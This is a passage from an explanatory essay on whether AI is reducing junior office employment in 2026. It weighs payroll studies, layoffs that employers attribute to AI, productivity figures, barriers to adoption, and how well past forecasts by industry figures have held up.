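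Some of the disagreement is real, though. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* concludes that exposure to AI doesn't appear to be driving the weak market for graduates, and notes that fewer of them work in jobs that need no degree than after the 2008 recession. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence linking unemployment in 2026 to how easily an occupation's work can be done from home. Managers may be reluctant to hire beginners they can't train in person. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still see the gap after allowing for remote work, but another team, using online career profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work explained much of it.

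### Junior bankers, consultants and lawyers

The Stanford shortfall pools hundreds of occupations, so it doesn't measure the effect on the three professions that Mercor tested. The exposed occupations include bank tellers, file clerks, receptionists and bookkeeping clerks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list lawyers and financial managers among the jobs that can be done from home but have relatively low exposure, because they involve so much contact with other people. Mercor, by contrast, rates lawyers and legal secretaries as similarly exposed, so a study's findings about legal work can depend on which exposure index it uses.

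A sample of 22- to 25-year-olds also contains very few new lawyers, because someone who goes straight from college through three years of law school starts work at about 25. Junior analysts at banks and consultancies do fall in that age range.

Layoff announcements show no wave of dismissals in banking, consulting or law. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists nine industries, out of 30, that announced more cuts in the first 11 months of 2026 than a year earlier, and none of these three is among them. The most closely related industries on the list are financial technology, where cuts rose 254% to 15,034, and insurance, where they rose 133% to 13,921. But a bank that hires 60 analysts instead of 100 announces no layoffs, so these counts can't show whether the professions are hiring fewer juniors.

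It may also be too early to see any effect of the latest agents on these juniors. Large banks and law firms recruit many of them through internships, often a year or more before they start full-time work. Many of those who started in the summer of 2026 would have received their offers when the best agents still failed most of Mercor's tasks.

### The layoffs that employers blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that American employers announce and records the reasons they give. 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a report from a Chinese financial news site, gives the firm's latest counts for AI:

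| Period | Cuts blamed on AI | All announced cuts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–November 2025 | 54,694 | 1,170,821 | 4.7% |
| January–November 2026 | 142,393 | 692,510 | 20.6% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 75,321 | 27.9% |

The number of job cuts blamed on AI rose by 160%, but AI's share of all cuts more than quadrupled. The share rose faster because other cuts fell; the government sector, for example, announced 92% fewer. If total cuts had stayed at their 2025 level, AI's share would have been about 12%. The 142,393 jobs are fewer than one in a thousand American jobs.

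The monthly count of job cuts attributed to AI is erratic. *AI remains top reason for US job cuts for third straight month* (Revell, 2026) reports that employers cited AI more than any other reason for three months in a row up to May. The count then fell to only about 1,300 in October, before rising sixteenfold in November. AI's abilities did not change that much in a month, but a few large companies can dominate the count when they announce their plans.

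One of them was probably the household-goods maker Procter & Gamble, which said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20–30% by 2030. Consumer products led all industries that month with 16,807 cuts, and Ohio, where the company has its headquarters, led all states with 15,790. Product supply mostly means factories and logistics, so much of November's apparent surge in AI layoffs may come from one company's plan to automate physical work over four years.

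In cases closer to office work, the technology companies Block, Snap and Atlassian have all announced large cuts that they linked to AI, and the insurer Allstate plans to operate with fewer staff. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) reprinted remarks by Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that tracks layoffs, who said that AI "was back in a big way" in November. He thought the difference this time was that insurers and makers of consumer products were citing it as part of long-term plans.

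Critics say that companies often use AI as an excuse for job cuts, because telling investors that AI has made 1,000 people unnecessary sounds better than admitting to hiring too many or losing customers. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom Fairlie and Wu quote, said that until December 2025 AI "was not actually good enough to do any of the jobs" that firms were cutting. The January scores on APEX-Agents support his claim for whole jobs in three professions. But a firm can also cut staff because AI speeds up those who remain, or because it expects AI to improve. Andreessen invests in AI companies, which gives him a reason to play down the link between AI and job cuts.

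Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports a practical test from Challenger's firm and Lightcast, which analyses labour-market data. A company that blames AI for job cuts should be able to name the work that AI changes. An insurer that has automated the first reading of claims could do this, but a company that mentions only "efficiency" probably couldn't.

The count can also be too low. Employers don't announce it when they leave posts unfilled after people leave, and payroll data suggest that most of the change has happened this way. Layoffs may now account for more of it in some places. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses unemployment insurance claims to track AI-related job losses. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite it as suggestive evidence that exposed graduates in California are losing jobs at higher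 rates. But claims data miss most graduates who have never been hired, because they generally can't claim.

### The newest employment and productivity figures

The American economy lost 6,000 jobs in November 2026, although analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). The largest losses Rainey lists were in leisure and hospitality, transportation and warehousing, and government, not in banking or consulting. Unemployment still fell to 4.0% because the labour force shrank by about 178,000 people.

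Carl Weinberg, an economist at High Frequency Economics, called the report "awesomely strong". He argued that firms can't add many jobs when nearly everyone who wants one has one. A gloomier reading is that people have given up looking for work. The labour force has shrunk by a million in a year, and the unemployment rate doesn't count those who left. Fairlie and Wu's wider measure is somewhat reassuring about young graduates, at least up to August.

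Productivity, or output per hour worked, should rise if AI lets fewer people do the same work. In October, Barton wrote that it still showed little or no sign of AI. The next figures were stronger, with output per hour growing at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the first estimate in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) then raised the estimate to 4.9%, the highest since 2020. Output grew at the same rate, while hours worked didn't change.

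That would be expected if agents were taking on work, but a single quarter is weak evidence, and a 1.3-point revision shows how uncertain these estimates are. Over the whole year, productivity grew 2.4%, just above the average of 2.2% since 1947. Growth has averaged 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% in the previous business cycle, but that period includes nearly three years before ChatGPT. The statistics also don't show whether growth came from agents at a law firm, better logistics, or companies managing with fewer workers because they can't find more.

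According to the same release, workers received 52.7% of output as compensation, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Nadella had warned Patel about this kind of imbalance. AI is only one possible cause, since the share can fall whenever profits grow faster than pay.

### Why employment lags behind ability

About half of American workers had used AI at work by 2025, but their use was uneven. The Yale researchers found little correlation between the occupations in which AI could save time and those in which people actually used Claude. People used Claude mainly for coding and writing. Lawyers and bankers faced more obstacles than programmers did, including confidential data, regulation and liability for mistakes. Even a capable agent would have needed a compliance department's approval before opening a client's files.

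The need to check agents' work further delays their effect on jobs. A firm learns how far it can trust an agent only by reviewing its work for a while, and meanwhile it pays for both the agent and the reviewer. It also has to decide who reviews what, put its files in order and change how it bills clients. Jobs can last long after AI becomes able to do the work. The Yale researchers wrote that AI could already outperform doctors at radiology, yet radiologists were busier and better paid than ever.

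A firm that wants fewer employees usually shrinks by not replacing everyone who leaves. Suppose a bank employs 100 analysts, 25 of them leave every year, and it decides it needs only 80. It can hire 5 people that year instead of 25 and dismiss no one. The number of analysts falls by 20%, but openings fall by 80%. Experienced staff would barely notice, while that year's graduates would find almost no jobs. Part of the drop in hiring would be temporary. The next year 20 of the 80 would leave and the bank would hire 20 replacements, so a forecast based on the first year alone would be too gloomy.

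This delay weakens TechCrunch's explanation of why offices had changed little before 2026. AI's low ability was one reason, but people also weren't using it in many jobs where it could have helped. In the payroll data, most of the shortfall in junior jobs had appeared by July 2025, when agents would probably have failed more than four out of five of Mercor's tasks. If AI caused much of that shortfall, it can reduce hiring long before it can do a junior's work unaided, and a low score was never good evidence that junior jobs were safe. If it didn't, AI had changed offices even less than the Stanford figures suggest.

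The employment data in the Stanford study end in June 2026, before Mercor published any of the scores above 60%, so nobody can yet use them to show whether the newest agents replace workers. Computers and the internet took decades to change workplaces fully, but AI could spread faster because offices need no new machines to use it. Businesses that build Claude into their own software already use it mostly to automate, in 77% of the tasks that the Yale researchers examined, whereas about half of the ordinary chatbot's use was to help people with their work.

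But anyone can excuse a failed prediction by saying the effects are delayed, unless they also give a date or a sign to look for. So far, firms have mainly cut back on hiring beginners, according to the Stanford team's evidence. If AI is replacing office workers, hiring should also slow for experienced workers in occupations exposed to AI, and those workers should start to lose jobs more often than other people.

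### Predictions that have come due

The employment figures contradict Geo.tv's version of the prediction, in which AI would soon start taking over office workforces, if "soon" meant 2026. Fairlie and Wu also found no spike in unemployment among the class of 2026, which Larry Fink of BlackRock had feared could have the highest rate for new graduates in years. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that he expected more displacement by now than has occurred.

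Amodei's prediction of May 2025 was for some time between May 2026 and May 2030. By May 2026 AI had not eliminated half of entry-level office jobs or raised unemployment to 10%. Even if AI caused the entire 19% shortfall among young workers in exposed occupations, the shortfall would have to more than double to reach half. But the decline has taken the form he expected, starting with junior workers and with posts that firms don't fill. He also reportedly said that software engineers would be obsolete by January 2027. Technology companies announced 178,450 job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, 16% more than a year earlier, but cuts on that scale fall far short of making the profession obsolete.

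McCrory's forecast that AI would not noticeably raise unemployment before July 2027 has held so far. Suleyman's prediction isn't due until that year either.

Nadella accepted that there would be some displacement, a claim too vague for these figures to refute. Employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in exposed occupations has grown, which is compatible with his view that people would move on to new work, at least for those who already have careers. This growth doesn't show whether beginners will be able to get the new work.
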